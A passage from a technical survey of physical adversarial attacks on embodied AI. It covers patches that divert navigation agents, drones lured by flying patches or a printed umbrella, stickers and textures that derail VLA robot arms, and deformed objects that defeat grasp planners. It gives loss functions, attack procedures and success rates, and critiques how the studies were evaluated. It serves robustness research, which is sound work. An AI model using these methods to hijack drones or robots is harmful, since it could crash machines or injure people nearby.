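Attackers can make an agent stop much more easily than they can send it on a multi-step detour. On R2R, at least about a quarter of the diverted agents ended at neither the instructed destination nor the attacker's. On RxR, most agents reached the attacker's destination but kept going. Yang and colleagues attribute this to HAMT's training on long RxR routes, which taught it to take more steps before stopping.

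The number of views used in the optimization mattered more than the strength of the pattern. In a test on 147 cases, optimizing only on the panorama beside the object sent the agent to the attacker's destination in 4.08% of cases. Adding the panoramas from the next two steps raised this to 19.05%. Raising the limit on color change from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate only from 16.33% to 22.45%. Larger objects worked better, and sofas and tables worked best. Whether the instruction mentioned the altered object made no detectable difference.

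An attacker would need HAMT's parameters and a 3D model of the building. Yang and colleagues moved the agent along its correct route up to the object and only then let it choose its own actions, so the rates assume that the agent reaches the object. They tested the attack only in simulation and left physical deployment to future work.

### Patches carried by a second drone

All the attacks so far depend on the agent looking at the right thing. A second drone can carry a patch to wherever it works best in the victim's image, so the attacker can produce a chosen view instead of needing a patch that works from many. These patches act on the network a drone uses to follow a person, unlike counterfeit GPS signals or the rooftop signs that CHAI used to misdirect a drone's landing.

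In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network for the palm-sized Crazyflie drone. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 × 96 pixels and estimates a person's distance, sideways position, height and heading relative to the drone. A conventional controller uses the estimate to keep the person in the center of the view. Whoever controls the estimate therefore controls the drone's movement, even though the network doesn't choose actions and wasn't trained by reinforcement learning.

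For each false position **p̄**ₖ that the attacker wants the network to report, the attack needs a placement *T*ₖ, which gives the patch's size and location in the image. It minimizes

*L* = average over images *C* of Σₖ ‖ **p̄**ₖ − *f*( *C* with patch *P* at *T*ₖ ) ‖

where *f* is the network. The placements don't include rotation, because an ordinary drone can't hover while tilted to one side. Hanfeld and colleagues compared four ways to optimize the patch and the placements:

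- Fixed optimization draws the placements at random and adjusts only the patch, as an earlier attack on person detectors did.
- Joint optimization adjusts the patch and the placements together by gradient.
- Split optimization alternates. It first improves the patch with the placements held still, then tries the current placement and 19 random ones for each target, improves them all slightly and keeps the best.
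- Hybrid optimization begins like the joint method, then freezes the patch and searches for placements as the split method does.

On images that the optimization had not used, the hybrid method's loss was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's. The random search took about 30 times as long to compute, and fixed optimization did worst. Starting from a picture of a face also helped. The best patch made this way reached a loss of 0.024, compared with 0.053 when starting from random noise and 0.099 when starting from a blank white patch, though the finished patches no longer looked like faces to a person.

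### Flying the attack

The first paper includes no flight tests. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several patches and tested it in flight. An attacking drone could carry up to four patches, one on each side of a box, and turn to show the victim the one the attack requires. The optimization learns which patch suits each false position. Using three patches instead of one reduced the loss considerably, but using five reduced it little further.

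The drone runs a compressed version of the network that stores its parameters as whole numbers. On this version, a patch made by joint optimization had a loss of 0.046 if it was optimized on the compressed network and 0.052 if it was optimized on the original. With the split method, the losses were 0.048 and 0.192. An attacker who has the published network but not the version on board could therefore lose most of the patch's effect, depending on the method.

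During flight, the attacking drone repeats four steps:

1. For every false position in its list, calculate where the victim would fly if it believed that position.
2. Choose the one that brings the victim closest to the point where the attacker wants it.
3. Look up the patch and placement for that false position, and work out from the camera's optics where the patch must hang in the air.
4. Fly there and turn the right patch toward the victim.

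The attack requires knowing where both drones are at every moment. Hanfeld and colleagues used two patches and five false positions to make the victim drone follow a smooth curve that swung half a meter to either side, and they report the drone's average distance from that curve.

| In the flight space | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and a person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Victim and attacker | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
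| Victim, attacker and a person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The victim normally follows the person, so the first row shows how far it is from the attacker's curve without an attack. The attack lowered the error in both other rows, and the victim visibly followed the patch part of the time. But Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person distracted the victim during the second half of the last flight, and that the low error there is partly due to the path the person walked.

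The errors are also large relative to the size of the curve. If the curve were a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would be about 0.32 meters off on average, slightly better than the best attack. The experiment didn't include a flight in which the second drone carried a blank board or an ordinary picture, so some of the effect could come from any large object in front of the camera. The flights show that a printed patch in the air can pull this network's predictions away from a person, but the control was too imprecise to justify the word "kidnapping". Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the drag of the patch, which kept the attacking drone slow.

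### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

A person being followed can carry the pattern, so the attack doesn't need a second drone. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed one on an umbrella, which is easy to carry and naturally faces a drone overhead. Earlier physical attacks on tracking software used television screens, sheets of paper or projectors, which are hard to carry, barely visible from the air or too weak in daylight.

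The drones in this study use a tracking network that compares each new image with a picture of the target taken at the start and draws a box around the target. As with Frontnet, the network only supplies an estimate, and a conventional controller acts on it. The controller turns the drone to center the box and flies it forward or backward to keep the box the same size. If the umbrella makes the box too small, the controller flies the drone closer, as it would if the person were too far away.

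The geometry explains why a single successful image isn't enough. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose the drone set out to keep a distance *d*₀, and the umbrella makes the network draw the box at a fraction *r* of its proper width. The controller is satisfied when the shrunken box matches the original one, which happens at

*d* = *r* · *d*₀

A pattern that always halves the box therefore brings a drone from 10 meters to 5 meters, where it stops. To pull the drone closer, the pattern has to shrink the box more as the umbrella fills more of the image. Xie and colleagues designed their pattern to do this and to keep the box's movement consistent over time, so that checks for sudden jumps wouldn't expose the attack.

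They tested it on a drone they built, with full knowledge of its tracking network, and report that every attempt pulled the drone close enough to capture it, attack its sensors at short range or crash it. They then flew against three commercial drones whose software they couldn't inspect, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, and demonstrated captures or crashes. These tests ran in closed loop on real hardware, including commercial products, so they are much stronger evidence of physical effect than the indoor attacks. The task is narrower, however, because a drone following one person at up to 20 meters keeps its camera pointed at the attacker the whole time.

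## Printed patches against robot arms

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

In the drone attacks, a conventional controller stood between the misled network and the motors. A VLA, by contrast, turns the images and the instruction directly into a movement, which the arm's own controller only carries out. An action usually consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation, and one for the gripper.

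OpenVLA, the model that most of these attacks target, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins and gives every bin a probability, as a language model does with words. It then outputs the token for the most probable bin. A white-box attacker can optimize a patch to raise or lower the probability of any bin.

The models π0 and π0.5 produce a whole chunk of actions at once, by a method called flow matching. They start from random numbers ε in the shape of a chunk and improve them in *K* = 10 small steps:

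*A*(τ + 1/*K*) = *A*(τ) + (1/*K*) · *v*( *A*(τ), *o* ),  starting from *A*(0) = ε

Here *o* is the observation, τ runs from 0 to 1, and *v* is a learned velocity, the network's estimate of the direction from the current numbers toward a good chunk. The arm carries out the first few actions of the finished chunk, then the policy starts again with a new image. Flow matching doesn't use bins, so a loss that raises or lowers a bin's probability doesn't apply to it.

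These policies are mostly trained by imitation. To train *v*, the developers take a chunk *A* from a demonstration, mix it with noise to get τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε, and teach the network to output *A* − ε. OpenVLA learns to give a high probability to the bins of the demonstrated action. Neither kind of model assigns values to actions, so an attacker can't look up the worst one, as was possible with the Anki robot, and needs another definition of a bad action.

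### Three objectives for a model that outputs tokens

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed three attack objectives. (This is a different team from the one that made a patch from the first frames of a run.) Its baseline attack lowers the probability of the correct bin, but the model may then output the next bin, which differs by only about 0.007, so the arm hardly deviates.

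The first objective, UADA, pushes each number as far from the correct one as possible. If *y*ᵢ is the demonstrated value for dimension *i*, the attacker takes whichever end of the allowed range lies farther from it, *y*ᵢfar, and minimizes

*L* = Σᵢ ( *ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢfar )²

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the average of the bin values weighted by the model's probabilities. The average changes smoothly with the pixels, so it supplies a useful gradient even when the most probable bin stays the same.

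UPA considers only the three position numbers and tries to turn the movement away from its proper direction:

*L* = α · cos( *ŷ*, *y* ) + β / ‖ *ŷ* − *y* ‖

The cosine is lowest when the arm moves opposite to the correct direction, and the last term shrinks as the distance from the correct movement grows. The weights α and β balance the two terms.

TMA is a targeted attack that minimizes the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and a value *t* the attacker picks for one or more dimensions. In the experiments *t* was zero, so the patch should stop the arm from moving along the chosen axes.

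Wang and colleagues optimized each patch over many recorded images, with random rotation and shear. They made one set of patches using the OpenVLA version trained on LIBERO-Long, and another using the base OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots. They label the second set "physical" but tested both in the simulator. The attacks targeted four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on a different LIBERO suite, with 500 runs per suite. The patches were placed so that they covered neither the robot nor any object. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four suites, for attacks on the three position numbers.

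| Patch | Made with simulated data | Made with real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Lower the probability of the correct bin | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, target zero | 100% | 86.6% |

With simulated data, the size of the action error distinguishes the better objectives from the baseline more clearly than the failure rate, because even the baseline made almost every run fail. Wang and colleagues measure this error as a share of the largest possible error. For movement along one axis, it was 21.0% with UADA and 14.1% with the baseline, so an average error of about a fifth of the maximum was enough to make nearly every run fail.

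The targeted attack's success depends on which dimension it freezes. Freezing rotation about one axis raised the failure rate only to 67.6%, probably because many tasks don't require the hand to turn that way. Larger patches also caused more failures when the targeted attack was tested with patches covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image.

Some of the patches look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data showed few kinds of robot from few camera positions, so the models learned to rely on the arm's appearance. A later attack, VLA-Hijack, also targets the model's view of the robot's own body.

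The UADA patch was tested on a real UR10e arm with one fixed camera, in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The arm failed in just over 43% of them. No failure rate is reported for the same arm without a patch, so it isn't clear how many of these failures the patch caused.

### Derailing flow matching at its first step

UADA doesn't work nearly as well on models that use flow matching. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that such models only seem robust because earlier attacks ignored the ten steps that produce a chunk. Their patch acts on the velocity instead of the finished action. The attacker maximizes

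*L*(*p*) = E ‖ *v*( ε, *o* ⊕ *p* ) − *v*( ε, *o* ) ‖²

which is the difference that the patch *p* makes to the velocity at the first step, averaged over 696 images from LIBERO-Spatial. The patch is in the image during all ten steps, but the loss considers only the first. This makes the optimization cheap, since the attacker never has to compute the other nine.

An error in the first step carries over because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Tae and Lee tested this by giving the network an image with the patch at a single early step and a clean image afterwards. The velocity error shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

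The patch covers 32 × 32 pixels of the 224 × 224 image from the wrist camera, about 2% of it, which would correspond to a sticker of 2 to 3 centimeters on the gripper. On π0.5 it had to be 64 pixels wide, or about 8% of the image. Tae and Lee ran 100 trials per suite on all four LIBERO suites and repeated everything with three patches made from different random seeds. They report the share of the clean model's successes that the attack removed:

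| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA, which distorts the image encoder's output | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95.0% of runs and π0.5 in 97.3%. UADA's results on π0.5 varied widely between patches. On LIBERO-Spatial, the mean failure rate over three patches was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 points, which is only possible if one patch made nearly every run fail and the other two had almost no effect. So UADA can break π0.5, but its optimization often fails to find a working patch. Part of DRIFT's advantage is that it finds one more reliably.

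More surprisingly, Tae and Lee's patches became weaker when the loss covered more steps. Average attack success against π0 fell from 99.8% to 77.5% with the first three steps in the loss, and to 79.7% with the first five. They found that the changes to the patch that most disturb the first step partly oppose those that most disturb the last, so the gradients partly cancel when added. When they removed the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them, success returned to 100% with three or five steps but rose only from 14.9% to 30.9% with all ten, so conflicting gradients explain only part of the drop. Patches trained on any one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while those trained on any one of the last four had almost no effect.

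In five closely examined runs, the patched arm closed its gripper within the first 7 control steps, whereas the clean policy closed it at about step 46. The arm then moved through the scene with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimeters.

The gripper is a convenient place for a patch because the wrist camera moves with the hand, so a sticker there stays in view at nearly the same pixels throughout the run. Tae and Lee's method of pasting the patch at fixed pixels is therefore more realistic for the gripper than for a table. However, they did not vary the lighting, angle or printed colors during optimization, or test a printed patch on a real arm. They also found a sharp threshold in pattern strength. The attack removed at most 8.2% of successes when each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 97% when the limit was 0.1. A printed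 patch starts with colors well above this threshold, but the attack could fail abruptly if printing or lighting weakened the pattern enough.

The attacker also needs the right model. A 64-pixel patch made for π0 removed only 8.9% of π0.5's successes.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

All the patches so far are conspicuous blocks of color. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, called DURA, makes patches that could pass for ordinary pictures by using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. The attack works as follows:

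1. Take an ordinary picture, compress it with the generator's encoder, and partly cover it with noise.
2. Let the generator remove a little of the noise.
3. Shift the result slightly in the direction that makes the robot's action more like the one the attacker wants.
4. Repeat until the noise is gone, each time blending in 20% of the corresponding result from a run without the attack, which keeps the picture from drifting too far.

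The loss averages over many images from different tasks and weights errors in position more than errors in rotation or grip. With full access to the model, the attacker computes the shift by gradient. Without full access, the attacker tries 2,048 random variations of the compressed picture, runs the victim model on each, and combines them according to how well they worked. A hundred such rounds take about 205,000 queries per patch. An attacker could run that many queries on a copy of the model, but would have trouble running them on someone else's robot.

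On OpenVLA, patches made with full access to the model caused failure in every run on all four LIBERO suites. Patches made using only queries caused failure in 100% of runs on Spatial, 96% on Object, 68% on Goal and 80% on Long. On π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens, both kinds of patch caused failure in every run. In tests on Spatial with full access, the failure rate rose with patch size, from a modest rate for patches covering 1% of the image or less to 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%.

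DURA is a targeted attack, so the DURA experiments also measured how often the robot took the action the attacker chose. On OpenVLA, 82.0% of steps matched that action when the attacker had full access to the model, and 67.3% did when the attacker could only query it. Without a patch, 25.0% of steps already matched, because the chosen action sometimes occurs in normal operation.

In the real-arm test, a Franka arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the experimenters brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. Because the same arm reacted each time within one run, this is better evidence than a comparison between separate runs. But the experimenters show only one task, don't say how many times they tried it, and didn't repeat it with an ordinary picture. They also judged how natural the patches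 look using six automatic measures, without human raters.

### Moving the patch to choose what fails

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, an attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by placing a 25 cm × 25 cm patch under it. Unlike DRIFT's sticker, the patch lies in the scene, so the attack models how it appears to both the wrist camera and a fixed camera, accounting for perspective and for objects that partly hide it.

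The attacker optimizes the patch on FastWAM, a world action model. Such models learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. The ten LIBERO-Long tasks used for optimization need different movements, so no single wrong action would suit all of them. The attack instead changes the network's internal features just before they become actions. One version minimizes

*L* = − ( 1 − cos( *H*ₚ, *H* ) )

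where *H* holds the features for the clean image and *H*ₚ those for the image with the patch. Minimizing the loss turns the features as far as possible from their normal direction. The other version uses the size of the change relative to the size of *H*.

The experimenters then put the finished patch under objects in all four suites and tested it on FastWAM and on four models not used in the optimization, two world action models and two VLAs. The failure rates come from 400 runs per model and condition.

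| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch (cosine version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 61.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% |

The optimized patch did much more harm than the random one on every model, but its effect depended heavily on location. At three other places on the table, it made FastWAM fail in only 14% to 27% of runs, fewer than a random patch did under the object. The effect also varied between suites. On Spatial, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of runs with a random patch, 49% with the cosine version of the optimized patch, and 58% with the other version.

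To test whether the attacker can choose the object, the experimenters used six tasks with two things to move, such as putting a can of soup and a box of cream cheese in a basket. They moved the patch from under the object named first in the instruction to under the other one, without optimizing it again. With the cosine version, the robot completed the task in 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures, it still handled the object without a patch under it correctly.

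This supports the claim that the harm follows the patch, but any disturbance near the cream cheese would produce the same pattern if the robot handles the objects in the order the instruction names them, because it would have finished with the soup before reaching for the cream cheese. The test did not include a random patch. An older attack, UPA-RFAS, placed in the same way, cut success to 30%, and DRIFT cut it to 11%, so much of the control seems to come from the patch's position.

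An attacker would also need to know which objects the robot will handle and hide a large sheet under one of them. The experimenters printed both versions and report that both disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no trial counts or success rates for these tests.

### An optimized patch compared with plain noise

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared optimized patches with random noise, using an attack suite called VLA-Fool on a fine-tuned OpenVLA model in the LIBERO simulator. If noise did as much damage, attackers would have little reason to optimize a patch. The patches maximize the squared distance between the robot's normal action and its action with the patch, and imitate either a small object in the scene or something mounted on the arm. For the noise tests, the researchers altered the camera image with several kinds of random error. The table gives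 failure rates. Yan and colleagues don't report one for the undisturbed model, so the last row is from Wang and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA.

| Change to the image | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch resembling an object | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% | 75.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.87% |
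| Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.1% | 66.7% | 48.46% |
| None (Wang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |

The patch on the arm clearly did more damage than any noise. The average for Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, is misleading because most of the damage came from the Object suite. On Spatial and Goal, the failure rate was close to that of an undisturbed model. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did more damage than the object-like patch. So an optimized patch isn't always a stronger attack than noise, and a model's resistance to one kind of noise is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

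The noise and patch results aren't directly comparable, because the noise digitally alters the whole image, whereas a patch changes a small region. The number of trials also seems to differ. Yan and colleagues describe five trials per task, or 50 per suite, but the noise rates are consistent with 42 runs on Spatial, 30 on Object, 42 on Goal and 24 on Long, and the rates for the object-like patch are consistent with 500 per suite. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, which is short for the longer tasks and may have added failures on Long. Their formula places the patch in a fixed region of the image, so it is unclear how the patch on the arm follows the arm as it moves.

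### When the clean model also fails

OpenVLA fails in 46.3% of LIBERO-Long runs when nobody attacks it. An attack that did nothing at all would therefore have a failure rate of 46.3% on that suite, and DURA's experimenters, who report the plain failure rate as "attack success", would credit it with that much. A better measure is the share of successful runs that the attack spoils. If the robot fails in a share *c* of runs without the attack and *f* with it, that share is

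*r* = ( *f* − *c* ) / ( 1 − *c* )

Tae and Lee use this measure. It compares totals, so it can be negative if the robot happens to do better with the patch than without it, as in two of their transfer tests.

If *c* is the no-patch rate, the measure includes any harm from putting an unfamiliar object in view, whereas using the rate for an ordinary or random patch isolates the effect of the optimization. The table applies the formula to averages over the four suites, with the rate for the unoptimized patch as *c*. TMA-NES is a version of TMA that uses only queries, built for comparison in the DURA experiments.

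| Attack and victim | Failure, no patch | Failure, unoptimized patch | Failure under attack | Share spoiled by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPA, OpenVLA | 23.5% | 28.3% | 89.7% | 86% |
| DURA with queries only, OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 77% |
| TMA-NES, OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 5% |
| *One Patch, Many Policies*, FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% | 48% |
| *One Patch, Many Policies*, π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% | 66% |

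TMA-NES appears to succeed in 42.3% of runs, but an ordinary picture does almost as well. DURA is much stronger, though its strength varies by suite. On LIBERO-Long, an ordinary patch made the robot fail in 67% of runs, and DURA in 80%. If each figure comes from 100 runs, the 13-point difference is only just larger than chance would explain.

The correction matters most on real arms, which fail more often. In tests of the patch made from the first frames of a run, a real arm with no patch in view failed in 28% to 42% of trials, depending on the task. Those trials used a different arm and different tasks from Wang and colleagues' UR10e test, but they suggest that a failure rate of 43% could include many failures the patch didn't cause.

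Even a corrected failure rate does not measure how dangerous the failures are, because an arm that freezes and an arm that swings toward a person both fail the task. Wang and colleagues saw the UR10e move erratically and consider this a risk to people nearby, whereas the patch in the Franka test made the arm stand still.

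## Textures and shapes of the objects a robot grasps

An attacker can alter the object the robot has to pick up instead of placing a patch near it. Recoloring the object doesn't change its weight or how easy it is to hold, so it can only mislead the policy. In the notation of the first section, it changes the observation *o* = *g*(*s*) but not the physics *f*. Reshaping the object changes both, because the camera sees a different outline and the fingers press on different surfaces. A robot may therefore drop a reshaped can because its gripper can't hold it, even if the policy wasn't misled.

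### Passing gradients to an object's surface

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) attacks VLAs by recoloring the object that the robot must handle. LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that doesn't provide gradients for object colors. *Tex3D* therefore uses MuJoCo to run the task and draw the scene, and draws the target object a second time in Nvdiffrast, a renderer that does provide those gradients. It combines the two images with a mask, as is done for flat patches, to get the observation *o*ₜ at step *t*. MuJoCo supplies the object's position, the camera and the lighting at every step. With the object's original colors, the combined images raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points on any suite, so the second renderer itself does little harm.

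The attack works better when the two renderers match in geometry and lighting. The full attack made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of runs on average, compared with 65.8% without the geometric alignment and 76.8% without the lighting alignment. Drawing the whole scene in Nvdiffrast lowered the failure rate to 84.6% and took more than three times as long per step.

The attack optimizes one color for each corner point of the object's surface mesh and blends the colors in between. It adjusts far fewer values than optimizing a full texture image would, and the smoother pattern is less closely fitted to one model.

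### Giving more weight to the decisive frames

A run lasts hundreds of frames, but a robot that misses its grasp usually can't finish the task. The attack looks for decisive moments by measuring how quickly the view changes. A pretrained image network converts each frame into a list of features *z*ₜ, from which the attacker computes a speed and a change in speed:

*v*ₜ = ‖ *z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₋₁ ‖ / 2,  *α*ₜ = | *v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁ |

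The attacker rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the run and takes the larger as the frame's score *q*ₜ. The frame's weight is

*w*ₜ = exp(*q*ₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*q*ₖ / τ)

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer frames. The untargeted attack then chooses colors that maximize

Σₜ *w*ₜ · ‖ π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ ‖

averaged over several camera views, where *a*ₜ is the policy's action for the original object. The targeted attack instead minimizes the distance to a series of actions that lead the gripper to a different place.

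In one example run, the published frame weight is 0.20 at the start, 0.37 during the reach, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 during the transfer and 0.20 when the robot puts the object down. These values must be on a different scale from the formula's weights, because they add up to almost 2 and the formula's weights should add up to 1 over the whole run. The weighting helps, but most of the attack's strength does not depend on it. OpenVLA still failed in 82.1% of runs with equal weights for all frames and in 73.7% with random weights.

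### Failure rates and nearly invisible textures

Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials of each task. The table gives failure rates for the untargeted attack and, for the two controls, failure rates averaged over the four suites.

| Model | Original texture, average | Random-noise texture, average | Tex3D, Spatial | Tex3D, Object | Tex3D, Goal | Tex3D, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 95.8% | 81.1% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
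| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 71.8% | 65.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% |

The optimization turned 83% of OpenVLA's successful runs and 67% of π0.5's into failures, according to the previous section's correction formula with the noise texture as the baseline. Plain green, red, yellow or blue objects did little harm. A texture optimized on a single frame made π0.5 fail in 45.4% of runs on average, compared with 69.3% for the full method.

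The targeted attack caused slightly more failures, up to 96.7% for OpenVLA on Spatial. The robot's actions came close to the ones the attacker wanted, but the main paper doesn't give the same measurement for an undisturbed robot, so it is hard to tell how much control the attacker gained.

Chen and colleagues also varied how far each color could move from the original. L1, L2 and L3 allow changes of up to 16, 32 and 64 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. L0 has the same limit as L3 but adds a penalty for differences from the original, to make the change less visible. Failure rates rose from L1 to L3 and were slightly lower at L0 than at L3. All four levels caused many more failures than the original texture, including L0 and L1, which Chen and colleagues call nearly imperceptible.

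That description rests on sample images and an automatic similarity measure, not on tests with people. The rate above 90% for OpenVLA on Spatial is for a strong attack, not for the faintest textures. Faint patterns may also be the hardest to print, since a shift of 16 is only about 6% of the color range. DRIFT's gripper patch likewise lost most of its effect below a certain strength.

### How a texture stays in view

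A flat patch on a table can leave the wrist camera's view or disappear under the arm. But the robot has to approach the object to do its task, so a texture on the object gets larger in the camera's image just when a wrong movement matters most. The texture covers every side, so turning the object hides one part and reveals another. After the grasp, the object moves with the hand and the texture stays in view, although the fingers cover some of it, especially on small objects.

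In simulation, the failure rate under an earlier flat-patch attack on OpenVLA fell from 100% to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object rotated. Chen and colleagues measured failure rates of 80.8% to 88.1% for their textures under changes in camera angle, object rotation and object position. They also 3D-printed objects for a real Franka arm with one camera and ran each task 100 times. As the position varied, the robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the textured objects, against 49.8% to 56.6% with a flat patch optimized by expectation over transformation. The main text reports no failure rate for the same printed objects in their ordinary colors, so these results don't show how many of the failures the texture caused.

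Tex3D optimizes a separate texture for each task. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one texture for a plate or a bowl in all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite, intended to make the arm move upward. Averaged over two models, two suites and both objects, the success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. With a random-noise texture, it was 81.1%. All tests were in simulation.

Dai and colleagues also compared each action with the one the policy would have chosen at the same moment for the original object. On π0.5, the textures pushed the arm upward, as intended. On OpenVLA, the bowl texture cut success on Spatial to 25% but shifted the arm slightly downward on average, so the attacker disrupted the robot without controlling it. With the plate texture on π0.5, 33% of runs succeeded when the attacker tried to push the arm up, and 91% when the attacker tried to push it down, probably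 because an arm reaching for a plate has to move down anyway.

### Early objects that were hard to grasp

Work on difficult shapes began with grasp planners, programs that choose where a gripper should take hold. *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) trained a network on 6.7 million synthetic point clouds to predict from a depth image whether a grasp will succeed. The test set included eight objects with what the paper calls adversarial geometry. The planner succeeded on 93% of its attempts at these objects, which were also in its training data, so they were a difficult test rather than a successful attack.

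Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, 3D-printed the same eight objects and moved them while a robot was reaching for them. Their network, which was not trained on these objects, used new depth images to correct the robot's movement. It succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 88% for household items. Neither planner uses color, so a texture like Tex3D's would not mislead them.

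*Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) presents three algorithms for generating shapes that are harder to grasp. They were designed to lower the grasp reliability that Dex-Net 1.0, an earlier planner, calculates for a gripper with two parallel jaws. One algorithm randomly moved points on opposite faces, where the jaws would press, and another moved them systematically. The third used a generative adversarial network to produce families of shapes. The random method reduced graspability by 32% for intersecting cylinders, 12% for intersecting prisms and 32% for bottles. The network did best on prisms, reducing graspability by 36%. In physical tests with printed objects, all three methods made grasping harder.

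### What AdvGrasp makes worse

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AdvGrasp*, object that making a shape hard to hold from every side tends to produce conspicuous deformations. They start from one particular grasp and alter the object to weaken it. Their calculations treat a force and a torque (the turning effect of a force) together as a wrench, which has six numbers. They try to reduce two quantities:

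- Lift capability is the object's weight divided by the squeezing force needed to hold it. A lower value means that the gripper must squeeze harder.
- Grasp stability is the distance from zero to the nearest edge of the set of wrenches that the fingers can produce. A lower value means that a weaker push in the worst direction can break the grip.

Moving the object's center of mass away from the grip makes the object harder to lift, because gravity then twists it. Changing the angle of the surface under the fingers makes the grip less stable, because friction can only resist sideways forces up to a fixed multiple of the force pressing into the surface.

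### A worked example with a shifted center of mass

Suppose two flat, round pads of radius *R* = 1 cm squeeze a 1 kg object from the left and right, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.6, as in the AdvGrasp simulations. The pads hold the object at its center of mass. An attacker then moves the center of mass a distance *d* forward, at right angles to the line between the pads. Gravity produces a torque at the grip of

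torque = *m* · *g* · *d* = 1 kg × 9.81 m/s² × *d*

where *g* is gravitational acceleration. For a shift of 3 cm this is 0.29 newton-meters. Friction in the two pads must now carry the weight and resist the twist. If the pressure is even across each pad and we combine the two loads with the usual elliptical approximation, each pad must press with at least

*F* = ( *mg* / 2μ ) · √( 1 + (3*d* / 2*R*)² )

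| Shift of the center of mass | Added torque | Force needed from each pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 N·m | 8.2 N |
| 1 cm | 0.10 N·m | 14.7 N |
| 2 cm | 0.20 N·m | 25.9 N |
| 3 cm | 0.29 N·m | 37.7 N |
| 5 cm | 0.49 N·m | 61.9 N |

A gripper limited to 50 newtons per finger, as in the AdvGrasp simulations, could hold the object if its center of mass shifted forward by 4 cm, but not by 5 cm. The force needed also depends on the direction of the shift. If the object is 6 cm wide and its center of mass moves 2 cm toward one pad instead of forward, the torque is the same, but the pads need only 13.6 newtons because one can carry more of the weight than the other.

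An attacker could cause the 3 cm shift with no visible change by hiding a 0.3 kg weight inside an otherwise balanced 0.7 kg object, 10 cm from its center. However, a grasp's distance from the center of mass does not predict its success well by itself. In *Dex-Net 3.0*, Mahler, Matl and colleagues (2017) found that, for suction grippers, a rule based on this distance and the flatness of the surface had success rates as low as 67%, while a fuller model of the forces reached 100% on many of the same cases.

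### How AdvGrasp deforms an object, and its results

The attack surrounds the object with a box and spreads control points over the box's faces. Moving a control point bends the nearby part of the object. The search moves the points at random and keeps changes that reduce the two quantities, with a penalty for rough surfaces. At first it sometimes accepts a worse shape, to avoid getting stuck. After each of five cycles, it halves the spacing between points to make finer changes.

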